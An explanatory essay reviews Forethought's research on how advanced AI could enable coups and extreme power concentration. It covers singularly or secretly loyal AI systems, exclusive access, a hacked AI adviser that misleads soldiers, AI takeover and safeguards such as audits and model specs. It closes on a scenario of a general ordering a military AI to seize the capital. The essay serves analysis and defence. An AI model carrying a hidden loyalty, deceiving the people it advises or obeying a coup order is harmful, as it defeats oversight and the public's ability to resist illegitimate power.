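# Forethought's agenda for keeping power distributed after artificial general intelligence

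## Why does Forethought think AI could end the distribution of power, and why does it want to preserve it?

Forethought is a research nonprofit that studies how society could come through a period of very fast AI progress. According to its founders' launch post, *Forethought*, it started in mid-2024 with money from two wealthy donors, building on the older Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research. One of its priorities is to prevent extreme power concentration, in which a very small group that nobody can hold to account controls the most important decisions. It wants to preserve pluralism, in which many people and groups with different values keep a real say over the future. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration second among the world's problems and, according to Forethought's *Donate* page, named Forethought's research as one of the main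 influences on that ranking.

Most of the argument is in two texts from 2025. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about how a handful of people could take control of a country. *Better Futures*, a series of essays by the philosopher William MacAskill, partly written with Fin Moorhouse, is about why the future could fall far short of its potential even if humanity survives.

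Both take seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people do, and of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. Superintelligence could follow AGI quickly if AI speeds up its own improvement by doing AI research. People in the field call such a period an intelligence explosion. Alignment means making AI systems reliably do what the people responsible for them intend. Most of Forethought's worry is about who those people are, which the definition leaves open.

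### What rulers need from other people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar start from the observation that even dictators depend on other people's labour. Armies need soldiers, ministries need civil servants, and the economy needs a workforce. In a 2025 episode of the podcast AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gave the example of Ghana, which he said could function well only if the other parts of society cooperated. He said sufficiently powerful AI may make it possible to replace those parts of society.

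Broken into steps, the premise goes like this:

1. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers.
2. Those people can refuse, and a ruler who loses enough of them loses power.
3. AI and robots will become able to do the same work.
4. Leaders will actually put AI into those jobs, in the army and the civil service as well as in companies.
5. The AI will obey in the cases where people would have balked.

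Steps 1 and 2 are historical claims, and the other three are forecasts. Step 1 seems correct. Step 2 is true only some of the time. For example, human beings carried out Stalin's Great Terror, which killed about a million people. So AI would remove a check that is real but has failed before, sometimes for decades.

Step 3 requires AI far more capable than what existed when the three authors wrote. They calculate that if AI systems run as efficiently as the human brain by 2030, one company could afford to run millions or billions of copies around the clock. For physical work, they cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, though they grant that robots need significant technical progress before they match people at every task. Step 4 depends on incentives to automate. An army will automate quickly if it fears a rival,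 and a head of state gains from replacing officials who might object.

Forethought hedges most on step 5. It does not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, and it expects pressure to make these systems follow the law. It worries about singular loyalty, its term for AI systems openly obeying one leader instead of an institution or the law. This could arise without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario, tensions with a rival power are rising and the armed forces want robot soldiers quickly, so developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without a clear rule for what to do when the two conflict.

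If all five steps hold, strikes and mass disobedience lose most of their force, and a ruler could eventually discard even the allies who helped. This makes possible an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power by relying on advanced AI in place of human supporters. Secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve the interests of a particular person or group, could help such a group. So could exclusive access, where only a few people can use the most capable AI. Even without a coup, a compliant workforce makes it easier for an elected government to gradually dismantle checks and balances, a process called democratic backsliding. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar doubts that checks which evolved over centuries at human speed will work at AI speed.

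MacAskill writes in a forum post, *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, that human labour will soon become worthless after AGI, and that one person could in principle command the entire military and economy. A commenter replied that many people own investments, and that public funds could hold shares in AI companies and pay everyone a dividend. This is a better answer to the loss of income than to the loss of power, because, as Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* notes, capital is distributed far more unequally than the capacity to work. Ownership also lasts only as long as courts and police enforce it, and AI would staff both. The forecast is still open to dispute, and 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* lists the possibility that power stays distributed by default among the arguments against working on the problem.

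### Surviving and flourishing

Most people need no philosophy to dislike dictatorship. MacAskill's argument is an additional one, and it begins a long way from politics.

He treats the expected value of the future as the product of two factors, S and F. S is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, such as extinction or a permanent takeover by AI. F is how good we should expect the future to be if humanity avoids that loss, as a fraction of the best future it could feasibly reach.

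Take S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, which is close to what MacAskill believes. The future is then worth 0.08. Raising S to 1 brings it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Raising F to 1 brings it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. In general the ratio is S(1 − F) divided by F(1 − S), and the three ratios that MacAskill published are all correct:

| S | F | Gain if S rises to 1 | Gain if F rises to 1 | Ratio | Ratio for one percentage point of each |
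|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 | 99 |

The last column is the more useful one because nobody is going to raise F to 1. For small improvements, the ratio is S divided by F. On MacAskill's numbers, a percentage point of F is worth eight points of S, a figure he gives in a footnote. Working on F is therefore the better choice only if a point of F takes less than eight times as many resources to gain as a point of S. Nobody knows whether it does. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his view, and he claims only that the two kinds of work are "in the same ballpark of priority".

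The estimate of F is also uncertain. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put it below 1%. He later raised it to around 10%, then settled on 5–10%.

### Why not trust people to find the right values?

On this view, F is low because the best futures are a narrow target. But people often hit narrow targets when they aim at them, as aircraft designers do. A surprising number of readers of early drafts thought that even a global dictator, given good conditions for reflection, could reach one of these futures by working out what is valuable and then pursuing it. If they are right, it hardly matters who is in charge. MacAskill and Moorhouse address this argument in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025).

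Forethought doesn't treat present agreement about values as strong evidence of future agreement. People everywhere value health and wealth, but these are useful for nearly any goal. A life built for maximum pleasure and a life built for satisfying preferences both need medicine, so they look alike now, but they would diverge once technology could push each to its limit. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move apart as they do more, just as two walkers who leave the same spot are close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Past moral progress offers only limited reassurance, because much of it came from groups that protested on their own behalf. Animals such as chickens can't do this, and designers could build digital minds that never complain.

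If moral realism is true, meaning that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, the correct view may seem alien to most people, and those who learn it may not care to act on it. If realism is false, people start from different intuitions and revise them by different rules, and nothing makes their conclusions converge. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians, wanting as much happiness as possible, would still have to agree on which minds and experiences produce it most efficiently.

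Wealth may not fix this. Billionaires hold around $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, but they give away about $50 billion.

The realist half of the dilemma seems weaker. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that convergence is more likely if realism is true, and a superintelligent adviser might be very good at making an alien view feel compelling. Still, they have shown that convergence is doubtful, which is all their argument requires.

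Someone who expects that other people will not come to share their values might conclude that they should grab as much power as they can. Forethought argues that this would gain most people very little. A person with a billionth of the world's power who multiplied it a hundredfold would still gain less than a millionth of what the future could be worth by their own values. They could do more good in a world where many minds do converge, by helping that world go well. The argument is much weaker for the head of a leading AI company, who might multiply an already large share of power many times over. Forethought allows for this by limiting its conclusion to people who cannot enormously increase their own power, which unfortunately excludes the people the coup report is about.

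### Trade between value systems

If people don't come to agree about morality, they might be able to trade instead. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) describes how people with conflicting moral views can cooperate to reach an outcome that each considers better. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the idea to dividing up space. Most people might be content with a pleasant, recognisable utopia in the Milky Way, while a small group of utilitarians wants as much wellbeing as possible, no matter where it is. If the majority got the Milky Way and the utilitarians got the other reachable galaxies, both groups would get nearly everything they want.

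This only works if at least one of the people in power has the right values, which is more likely when power is spread among more people. If one person in a thousand has those values, ten rulers drawn at random would include such a person about 1% of the time, and ten thousand would almost always include one. Rulers are also not drawn at random, and MacAskill expects would-be dictators to be more likely than average to show sadism, narcissism, Machiavellianism or psychopathy.

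A world in which many groups bargain with each other also carries the danger that some will make threats. A group that cares nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat them to extort resources from a group that does care. On moral views that weigh bad things more heavily than good ones, even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could cancel most of the value of the future. Forethought admits that it has not studied the problem in depth, which leaves a real gap in the case for pluralism.

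Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) adds an economic argument. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming, but that nobody wants enough to pay for alone. Imagine a world with $100 trillion to spend. People want some basic goods. They care a good deal about private projects, such as simulated copies of themselves, and only very slightly about a good that everyone values. To each person a dollar of private project is worth five billion times as much as a dollar of the shared good. The spending then comes out like this:

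| Who decides | Basic goods | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Everything else | $0 |
| 10 billion people, acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

In the last row, each dollar a person agrees to contribute brings in ten billion dollars in total, which outweighs the five-billion-fold preference for private projects. The result has a sharp threshold, so the shared good would again get nothing if four billion people took part instead of ten billion.

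Forethought tentatively favours spreading power widely while keeping governments that can tax. It doubts that voluntary contracts would work, since each person does better by letting others pay. Breaking the world into millions of independent territories would lose the gains.

The result depends heavily on what people want. If they spend a fixed share of their money on shared goods whatever the price, which is roughly how people give to charity today, neither distribution nor coordination makes a difference. If people's private wants are quickly satisfied, a single ruler would have a lot of money left over and would fund more shared goods than many people who cannot coordinate, and for some preferences more than many people who can. Forethought also discusses the theory of evidential cooperation in large worlds, in which people treat their own choices as evidence about what similar minds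 elsewhere in the universe will choose. A dictator who accepted this theory would also have reason to fund shared goods. Overall, the paper makes a decent case for coordination and a conditional one for wide distribution.

### Arrangements that do not wear out

This would matter less if later generations could undo a bad distribution of power. In the past they usually could, because dictators die, heirs think differently and rivals invade. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that AI could remove these sources of change and so produce lock-in, an arrangement of power or values so stable that later generations cannot change it.

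His main example is a dominant power that wants its constitution to last forever. It trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce that constitution, and gives the AGI authority over robot soldiers and police. It keeps copies in many places so that no single attack can destroy them all. It also periodically reloads the original to check that the working versions have not drifted, as if Americans could ask James Madison what he meant. Other technologies could also help a regime last. Rulers might stop ageing or copy their own minds, and they could design the next generation of citizens, most of them AI, to approve of the regime, so that it would not need surveillance.

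A regime would not need all of this at the start. Leaders who are secure for ten years can use that time to become secure for twenty more, and then for forty. Because of this effect, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", the point of no return could come well before the technology for permanent rule exists.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) puts preventing autocracy first among the ways of keeping options open, because a plural world can still become an autocracy later, while an autocracy with these tools probably cannot become plural again. MacAskill grants that a dictator might choose to reflect or to hand over power, but a dictator never has to hear an opposing argument. His goal is "viatopia", a condition in which society can steer itself towards a very good future without having decided in advance what that future is. A democratic settlement could also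 become fixed too early, so he wants major new institutions to lapse unless people renew them.

### Objections

One commenter on *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* thinks that people agree more about what to avoid than about what to seek. If so, they would find it easier to agree on preventing catastrophe than on building a better future. MacAskill and Moorhouse have answered the claim that people already share the same values, but their answer doesn't fully address this objection, and the commenter may well be right. The objection does little to weaken the case for the work on power, however, because most people strongly want to avoid a permanent dictatorship.

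A participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* of April 2026 raised a related worry, asking why we shouldn't aim for steady improvement from where we are if, by Forethought's own account, humanity will probably miss the narrow target. Viatopia partly does this, since it means aiming for a society that can keep correcting its course. But that makes the huge multiples in the S and F table less important to the argument.

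The essays are also speculative, and MacAskill says he worries about being led astray by such abstract arguments. When another questioner in the thread complained that Forethought has a very specific picture of the world after AGI, Moorhouse replied that claims such as "small groups could misuse AGI" are fairly ordinary, and that a decent amount of credence in them is enough to justify the work. He did say he worries that some of Forethought's shared assumptions are hard for outsiders to pin down. His best reply was that longtermism, the view that effects on the very distant future should weigh heavily in our decisions now, is "rarely a crux", because these problems could matter enormously within our own lifetimes. That seems right, since someone could reject the arguments about S, F and the galaxies and still be alarmed by the five steps about soldiers and officials.

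The commenter who raised the asymmetry also makes the most radical objection, which is that superintelligence will decide everything, so the only thing that matters is getting a friendly one, and promoting democracy is beside the point. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, reject this "all or nothing" view. They argue that some problems will arrive before an aligned superintelligence is there to help, and that some chances to act will close early. Forethought gives a more basic reply in its discussion of who would govern a superintelligence project. Whoever builds the system has to decide whose orders or which principles it follows, and the obvious default is that the project's own board has the last word. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* concludes that a perfectly aligned AI serving someone staging a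 coup would be a catastrophe. *Extreme power concentration*, a LessWrong post from outside the group, makes much the same point.

The commenter could answer that a "friendly" system is one that is good for everyone, whatever its owners want, so politics would matter only until somebody built one. But the people running the project would choose between building that system and building an obedient one. If there are only a few of them and nobody can overrule them, it is hard to see why they would reliably choose the system that is good for everyone.

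## How could a small group take control with advanced AI, and how likely is it?

Between 1950 and 2010, more than 200 coups succeeded worldwide, but mature democracies have almost never had one. Forethought's explanation is that soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Someone planning a coup needs enough helpers, some claim on their obedience, and a way to beat opponents who have much the same weapons and advisers. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three risk factors that would weaken these obstacles. They have in mind AI that outperforms top human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

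### What AI changes for someone planning a coup

AI systems with singular loyalty remove the need for human helpers. A rushed military purchase could lead to such systems, but Forethought also thinks it is hard to specify what AI systems should do instead. Heads of state have legitimate authority, and an army has little use for robots that refuse too many orders. In a constitutional crisis, different authorities may disagree about what the law requires. In one of Forethought's scenarios, some engineers at an AI company want its system to follow ethical rules as well as the law, but managers overrule them because this would harm productivity. The system then carries out unethical but legal instructions, some of which make a later coup possible.

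Secret loyalties could let someone control AI systems that seem to serve the army or a ministry, much as a foreign government controls a spy. Unlike a president or a general, this person would not need a place in the chain of command. Forethought thinks they would most likely be an executive at a leading AI company. It worries that an entire AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems, and that outside auditors may have much weaker AI than the company they are checking. Secret loyalties are the most speculative of the three factors. Forethought wrote in 2025 that it would be very hard to give a prominent system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, and that detection methods would also improve.

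Exclusive access to the best AI takes away opponents' ability to fight back, because a would-be dictator no longer faces rivals with equally good tools. Forethought expects access to narrow, partly because fewer companies will be able to compete. Training costs keep rising, the first company to automate AI research might race ahead, and a government might merge the leading projects for national security. Access could also narrow within each company, because companies will restrict dangerous capabilities and AI systems may replace the researchers who now need the best models for their work. A chief executive or head of state could still demand an exemption from the restrictions.

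Each of these makes the others easier to get. AI staff that openly obey a chief executive are less likely than human staff to object if that executive wants to build a secret loyalty into later systems. A head of state with the best AI adviser could ask it whether the army's systems would support a coup. A system with a secret loyalty could help one person fully while giving everyone else worse advice. That person would in effect have exclusive access to its full help, even if everyone had bought the same product.

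### Who could do it, and how

Forethought describes four kinds of coup that use military AI, and then the conventional routes to power that AI would make easier.

| Path | Who could take it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering military AI to stage a coup | Head of state or senior officer | Robot forces that obey one person |
| Using a secret loyalty in military AI | Most likely the leader of an AI company | Robot forces, and vetting that fails |
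| Hacking military AI | Anyone with a large lead in hacking, inside or outside government | Robot forces, ideally with shared weaknesses |
| Building a new force quickly and secretly | Company leader, head of state or senior officer | AI that can design and make weapons without human workers |
| Conventional military coup | Senior officers | Human soldiers who go along with it |
| Democratic backsliding | Elected head of state | Officials who comply, or AI that replaces them |

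A coup would not require a fully automated army. A few battalions have sometimes been enough to take over a country, so long as the other units stayed out of it. For the same reason, AI could help human soldiers carry out a coup. In one scenario, most of the army relies on the same AI adviser, and a few officers hack it so that it tells everyone the coup already has broad support. The other soldiers might well have resisted if they had known what their colleagues thought.

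Building a secret army is the path that requires the most new technology. In Forethought's example, a company replaces all its employees with AI, makes years' worth of inventions in months and fills its factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break the company up, the chief executive has the robots make small attack drones. Only the drone production is secret. Everyone could see the factories being built, which gives a government some time to act.

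Backsliding needs the least new technology and is probably the most plausible path of the six. Governments already have many legal powers that they lack the staff to use. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce every minor law against political opponents. Loyal AI could also replace the staff of bodies that check the leader, such as electoral commissions. Forethought also compares governments funded by taxes on AI companies to those of oil states, which are funded by oil money instead of their citizens' taxes and tend to be less accountable. Governments that relied on AI companies for revenue might become less accountable too.

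Some governments say they want this kind of automation. According to Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Russia's digital development minister has said AI could replace half of the country's officials. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates has announced that AI agents will take over half of federal government operations within two years. These statements may be exaggerated, but they support Forethought's claim that leaders will want to put AI into government jobs.

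Taking over one country falls far short of controlling the future. 80,000 Hours points out that no single institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all of the important decisions. Forethought responds that the country leading in AI might come to dominate the others, so a coup in the United States, or perhaps later in China, could matter far more than a coup anywhere else.

### Concentration without a coup

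80,000 Hours illustrates a quieter route with a fictional company called Apex AI. In 2029 Apex builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Its competitors, some of them in China, are only months behind. The US government fears losing to China, so it puts all American AI development under a council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

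By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and another company 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models predict that blocking the merger would lead to economic collapse and a Chinese lead, and the proposal goes nowhere. The council's AI systems all run on Apex technology and subtly favour Apex, but less advanced models can't detect the bias. By 2035 the American economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated. Apex's executives could now openly seize control of the council, but they don't need to.

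80,000 Hours calls the scenario very stylised. It includes a secret loyalty and exclusive access, but most of the damage comes from the government taking its advice from a company with a stake in the decision, which is a familiar problem. A reader who doubts that AI will triple the economy by 2035 could still worry about that.

Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article and co-wrote the coup report, thinks power could become extremely concentrated while elections continue. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, she imagines voters choosing whichever candidate promises them the best material benefits. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people hear and believe, and voters don't mind because they are getting richer. Qureshi summarises her view as being that whether elections still matter may be a more important question than who wins them.

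This version is harder to resist than a coup because there's no single day when people would know to resist. It is also harder to define. Rich people already influence elections and newspapers, so Hadshar's picture would need a test for when influence becomes control. Without one, people could still be arguing about whether it had happened long after it was too late to do anything.

In Hadshar's scenario, a few people still hold power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity as a whole may eventually lose its influence for good, even if nobody seeks power. In their view, economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed people to take part. Once AI does the work better, organisations that keep people in charge lose out to those that don't. The companies that profit can then spend their money on influencing politics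 and public opinion. This makes it harder for governments to protect people's economic position, which makes the companies richer still.

Both arguments share Forethought's premise that societies have looked after people partly because they needed them, but they call for different remedies. Catching every plotter and breaking up every oligarchy would do little about the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because it would continue under well-meaning leaders who feared falling behind.

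### How likely is it?

In November 2026, Forethought's newsletter published *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the LessWrong user nonplus (2026). It estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve alignment. Someone who thinks there is only a 50% chance of both would get about 11.5% from those worlds. The estimate doesn't count an oligarchy of a hundred people, or gradual disempowerment, in which no human ends up in control.

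More than half of the risk involves a head of government. The largest routes are these:

- An autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Its ruler already controls the state and so needs no coup at home, only a big enough lead over everyone else. In practice this probably means China, because, as Gunitsky notes, most autocracies can't build the best AI systems and have to rent them from abroad.
- The head of government of a democracy teams up with a leading AI company. The politician has legal authority and command of the armed forces, and the company has the AI. Each of them removes the other's main obstacle.

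Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. According to nonplus, a company's main obstacle is its own government, which can notice the company's growing power and end it.

These figures have wide ranges. They combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Using such a model can help someone keep their opinions consistent, but it doesn't add new evidence. Small disagreements also grow quickly when a route has several steps. If a route needs four things to happen, it has a 6% chance when each has a 50% chance, and a 24% chance when each has a 70% chance. The ranking of the routes is therefore more useful than the 23%, and readers can check the reason for ranking company leaders lower.

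### Would a government stop a company in time?

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra is less sure that it would. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) argues that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, for example to patch software as fast as other AI finds holes in it. If one company's AI becomes much better than the rest, the police and the army may have to rely on that company for protection, even from the company itself. If the AI obeys the chief executive, the government would in effect depend on double agents. The company could also keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military.

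So far the evidence favours the government. In June 2026, Gunitsky reports, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic complied by shutting the models off for every customer until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. This shows that a government can quickly take a leading company's best products off the market. But the government knew about these products, and the company obeyed. If a company kept a far more capable system for its own use, the government might not know about it, and the company might not obey.

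It seems likely that a government would act before things got that far, since it's hard to hide huge data centres or a sudden jump in revenue. One reader replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and that the executive branch might then have a great deal of control over what the AI is trained to do. Nationalisation would stop the company leader but greatly strengthen the president, which roughly fits the estimates above.

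### Does one project have to pull far ahead?

Cotra says the top companies have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. She expects this to be less reassuring once AI speeds up AI research. If the leader is three months ahead when it automates its research, and automation makes its progress ten times as fast, then by the time the follower reaches the same point, the leader will have made as much further progress as would previously have taken thirty months. The gap then widens if progress keeps accelerating and narrows if the leader runs into diminishing returns.

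Forethought says the risk would be serious even without a single leading project, but significantly higher with one. A lead matters more for some paths to power than for others. A president whose robot soldiers obey every order doesn't need a lead, because the legislature and the courts have no robot soldiers of their own. Democratic backsliding doesn't require one either. Hacking an army or secretly building one does, and these are two of the three main paths open to a company leader. The third is to make AI systems secretly loyal to that leader, which auditors are more likely to detect if they have equally good AI. Close competition between companies therefore offers a lot of protection against their own leaders, but much less against heads of state.

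Some people doubt that AI will progress fast enough for a small group to take control this way. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which top AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but a 50% chance that all occupations would be automated only by 2116. It also says that an intelligence explosion might never start, or might fizzle out and let slower developers catch up. Events since then count against the slower forecasts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. rahulxyz (2026), who thinks people should ignore what AI companies say about risk, quotes the passage in a critical post, *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*. Amodei also says that this is starting to happen across the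 industry. If so, rapid progress is more likely, but no one company gains a decisive lead from it.

### Would the machines still need people?

Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier raise a different doubt. They agree that dictators would like to replace their subordinates with AI, because dictators have always had to choose between capable people who might betray them and loyal people who are bad at their jobs. But they argue that AI needs engineers to build, maintain and retrain it, and that a ruler can't judge the engineers' work. The engineers could decide which threats the ruler hears about, or delay warning of a coup by a few hours. Gunitsky and Schneier compare them to the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperors' bodyguards, who ended up selling the throne.

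Russia already treats such people with care. After technology workers began to leave in 2022, the government exempted them from conscription and subsidised their mortgages. Lian (2026) similarly argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that a regime that sees everything through surveillance still needs people to enforce its orders, and they can disobey.

These are good objections to the idea that today's dictators can soon do without people. They are weaker against Forethought's argument, which is about AI that can do the engineers' jobs and robots that can do the policemen's. Gunitsky limits his claim to the foreseeable future and mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that the systems would soon run themselves. Even if Gunitsky is right, power would not necessarily stay spread out, because a dozen engineers who can cut off a ruler's information are themselves a very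 small group that nobody can hold to account.

### Human coups and AI takeover

In an AI takeover, AI systems seize control for their own ends. Forethought thinks someone could stage a coup even if alignment fails. If nobody realised it had failed, the coup might work for a while, until the systems took power from the new ruler.

One argument 80,000 Hours lists against working on AI-enabled power concentration is that it might reduce other risks from AI. A single ruler could stop companies from racing each other, and racing is a large part of why people fear AI takeover. If a human takeover were a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, and replaced whatever would have happened otherwise, it would do more good than harm as long as the chance of AI takeover was above 10%. Many people who study the subject think the chance is higher than that.

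Both assumptions could be wrong. The threshold is the harm of a human takeover divided by the harm of an AI takeover, so if a human takeover were half as bad, the chance of AI takeover would have to be above 50%. Forethought's view that one ruler would probably miss most of what makes a future good suggests a ratio well above a tenth.

Successful AI-enabled coups also probably replace futures in which AI takeover was already unlikely. A coup leader has to give AI systems the means to seize a country, and can't have many people overseeing them, because most people would oppose the coup. That would give misaligned systems an excellent chance to take over, so if the systems hand power to the leader instead, alignment was probably going well. Suppose the chance of AI takeover is 20% overall, but would have been only 5% in the cases where a coup leader ends up in charge. On a scale where AI takeover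 is a loss of 100, each of those coups prevents an expected loss of 5 but causes a loss of 10. Coups that leave AI systems in charge make things even worse.

The inference could be wrong, because misaligned systems might keep a human ruler in place for a while to help them deal with other countries. A ruler who seems to be in charge may therefore not be. A coup in one country would also leave it racing other countries unless it was already far ahead. On balance, attempted coups probably make AI takeover more likely.

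But a measure against one danger can make the other worse. Cotra notes that keeping several companies at the same level would stop any one from dominating, but a tighter race leaves each company less time to make its systems safe.

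## What would stop AI systems, companies and armed forces from serving a coup?

Forethought believes that safeguards could make the risk of AI-enabled coups very low if people start work on them well before AI can help stage a coup. But a president or chief executive who wants to seize power may also decide whether to keep the safeguards. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that a determined leader could remove some of them, but think many potential coup leaders are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. Removing some of the safeguards would also take power away from other people, who could resist.

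| Safeguard | Risk factor | Who has to act | Who has a reason to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that AI obeys the law and refuses to help a coup | Mainly singular loyalty | AI companies, and governments as their customers | Leaders who want obedient systems |
| Audits of models and how companies trained them | Secret loyalty | Companies and outside auditors | Companies with trade secrets, and anyone with something to hide |
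| Security that binds executives too | Secret loyalty and exclusive access | Companies | Executives, and researchers whose work slows down |
| Several suppliers and divided command for military AI | Secret and singular loyalty | Armed forces and legislatures | Commanders, and suppliers hoping for a monopoly |
| Wider access and more oversight | Exclusive access | Companies and governments | Companies protecting a lead, and officials who fear leaks |

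### Rules for AI systems

A model spec is a document that describes how an AI system should behave, and the company trains the system to follow it. Forethought wants model specs to require AI systems to obey the law. It also wants them to explicitly forbid AI systems from helping anyone get around a company's security or insert a secret loyalty, because inserting a secret loyalty may not be illegal. In its view, AI in government should serve the public rather than any political party, and AI in a company shouldn't help executives escape their board's oversight.

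These rules are part of what Forethought calls AI character, meaning how obedient, honest, cooperative or altruistic AI systems are in different circumstances. Its paper *AI character is a big deal* says that choosing good characters for AI systems, and getting companies to build them, are among the most valuable things people can do today.

Forethought tentatively suggests banning AI weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers would deal with an uprising. This would preserve soldiers' ability to refuse orders in the situation where a coup leader most needs to remove it, but only if the country kept paying for a human army.

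Refusals won't catch every step towards a coup, because many look innocent on their own. Lobbying is legal, for example, and engineers have to find security holes before they can fix them. Forethought therefore wants companies to log people's requests and later compare them with what their jobs required. The largest AI research projects could also require approval from several people.

Somebody also has to interpret the rules. If AI systems follow what a spec's writers meant, those writers gain a lot of power, because they may have meant things that nobody else can find in the text. If the systems defer completely to a court or committee, that body could stage a coup, whereas today an army would probably ignore a supreme court that baselessly claimed the powers of the president and the legislature. If the systems rely on their own reading of the text, people will look for loopholes. Forethought's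 firmest advice is to spend a great deal of effort and computing power looking for strange cases, and to test the systems on those cases before anyone relies on the systems.

### Looking for secret loyalties

A model trained to hide its loyalty may pass every test, so Forethought wants independent auditors to examine the model's inner workings and training data, and ideally also the training code and its change history. Inserting a secret loyalty may take unusual techniques that are much easier to spot there.

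If one company is far ahead, the only AI good enough to help auditors check its models for secret loyalties may be its own, which could have the same loyalties. This is one of Forethought's main reasons for opposing a merger of the leading US AI projects, although it grants that a merger could reduce racing and make models harder to steal.

The security measures have to guard against a company's own chief executive as well as foreign spies. Forethought would split development between separate teams and have several people review all the code. Several people would also have to approve any use of a model that lacks safeguards. A company could store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that people could check later whether anyone had altered the model. This check wouldn't detect a secret loyalty inserted during training, because the company would take the fingerprint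 afterwards.

Fine-tuning, which means giving a finished model some extra training, is harder to control. Researchers do it all the time, and it can remove a model's safeguards. Forethought says this needs more research. It also wants companies to appoint a team that tries to get hold of an unguarded model or insert a secret loyalty, under conditions as realistic as possible. All these measures slow people down, so keeping the burden small matters a lot. An executive would find it harder to justify scrapping a precaution that adds almost no burden.

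### Sharing access

How widely to share an AI capability depends on what it can be used for. Forethought would share AI that is good at strategy with the public wherever possible. AI that is good at hacking should go first to the people who protect critical systems, and AI that can do AI research should go to employees and auditors. Military capabilities should stay restricted, and several government bodies should oversee them.

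Critics usually object that terrorists or hostile states could misuse what companies share. Forethought answers that companies have many options between giving access to one user and giving it to everybody. If auditors, board members and legislators from all the major parties had access, no leader would have a monopoly, and terrorists would gain little.

That is a good answer, but access to a model is only part of the advantage. Someone who can run a million copies is much more powerful than someone who can run ten. Forethought mentions this problem in an appendix and recommends rules against misuse for such cases, so it is relying on rules again.

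Forethought also wants AI companies to tell outsiders how capable their models are, including models they use only internally, and who is using them for what. It wants legal protection for employees who report wrongdoing. More controversially, it wants AI systems not only to refuse requests for help with a coup but also to alert independent people to them. A false alarm could do a lot of damage.

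### Three orders to an AI system

*Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (Davidson, 2026) describes situations where having AI obey the law and refuse to help with a coup conflicts with other things people want from it. The paper offers no solutions.

In one scenario, General Rennick commands a corps of robots, drones and driverless vehicles through a single AI system, which can direct all of them without human help. Rennick tells the system that foreign intelligence has compromised the civilian government. He orders it to send the corps to Washington to secure the Capitol, the White House and the Pentagon, jam Congress's communications and disperse protesters.

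If the system obeys, the general can stage a coup without persuading any soldiers. If it refuses and the general is telling the truth, the government may lose its defenders when it needs them most. Refusing still seems clearly better, because people may have time to correct a mistake if the corps stays in its barracks, but probably not if it has already occupied the capital.

Now suppose the general also has an authentic memorandum from the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office whose opinions bind the executive branch. In it, the office concludes that the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use troops at home, makes the deployment lawful. The AI system finds the reasoning unsound and has no other evidence that anyone has invoked the Act. The new head of the office is an associate of Rennick, but the system has no information about that connection.

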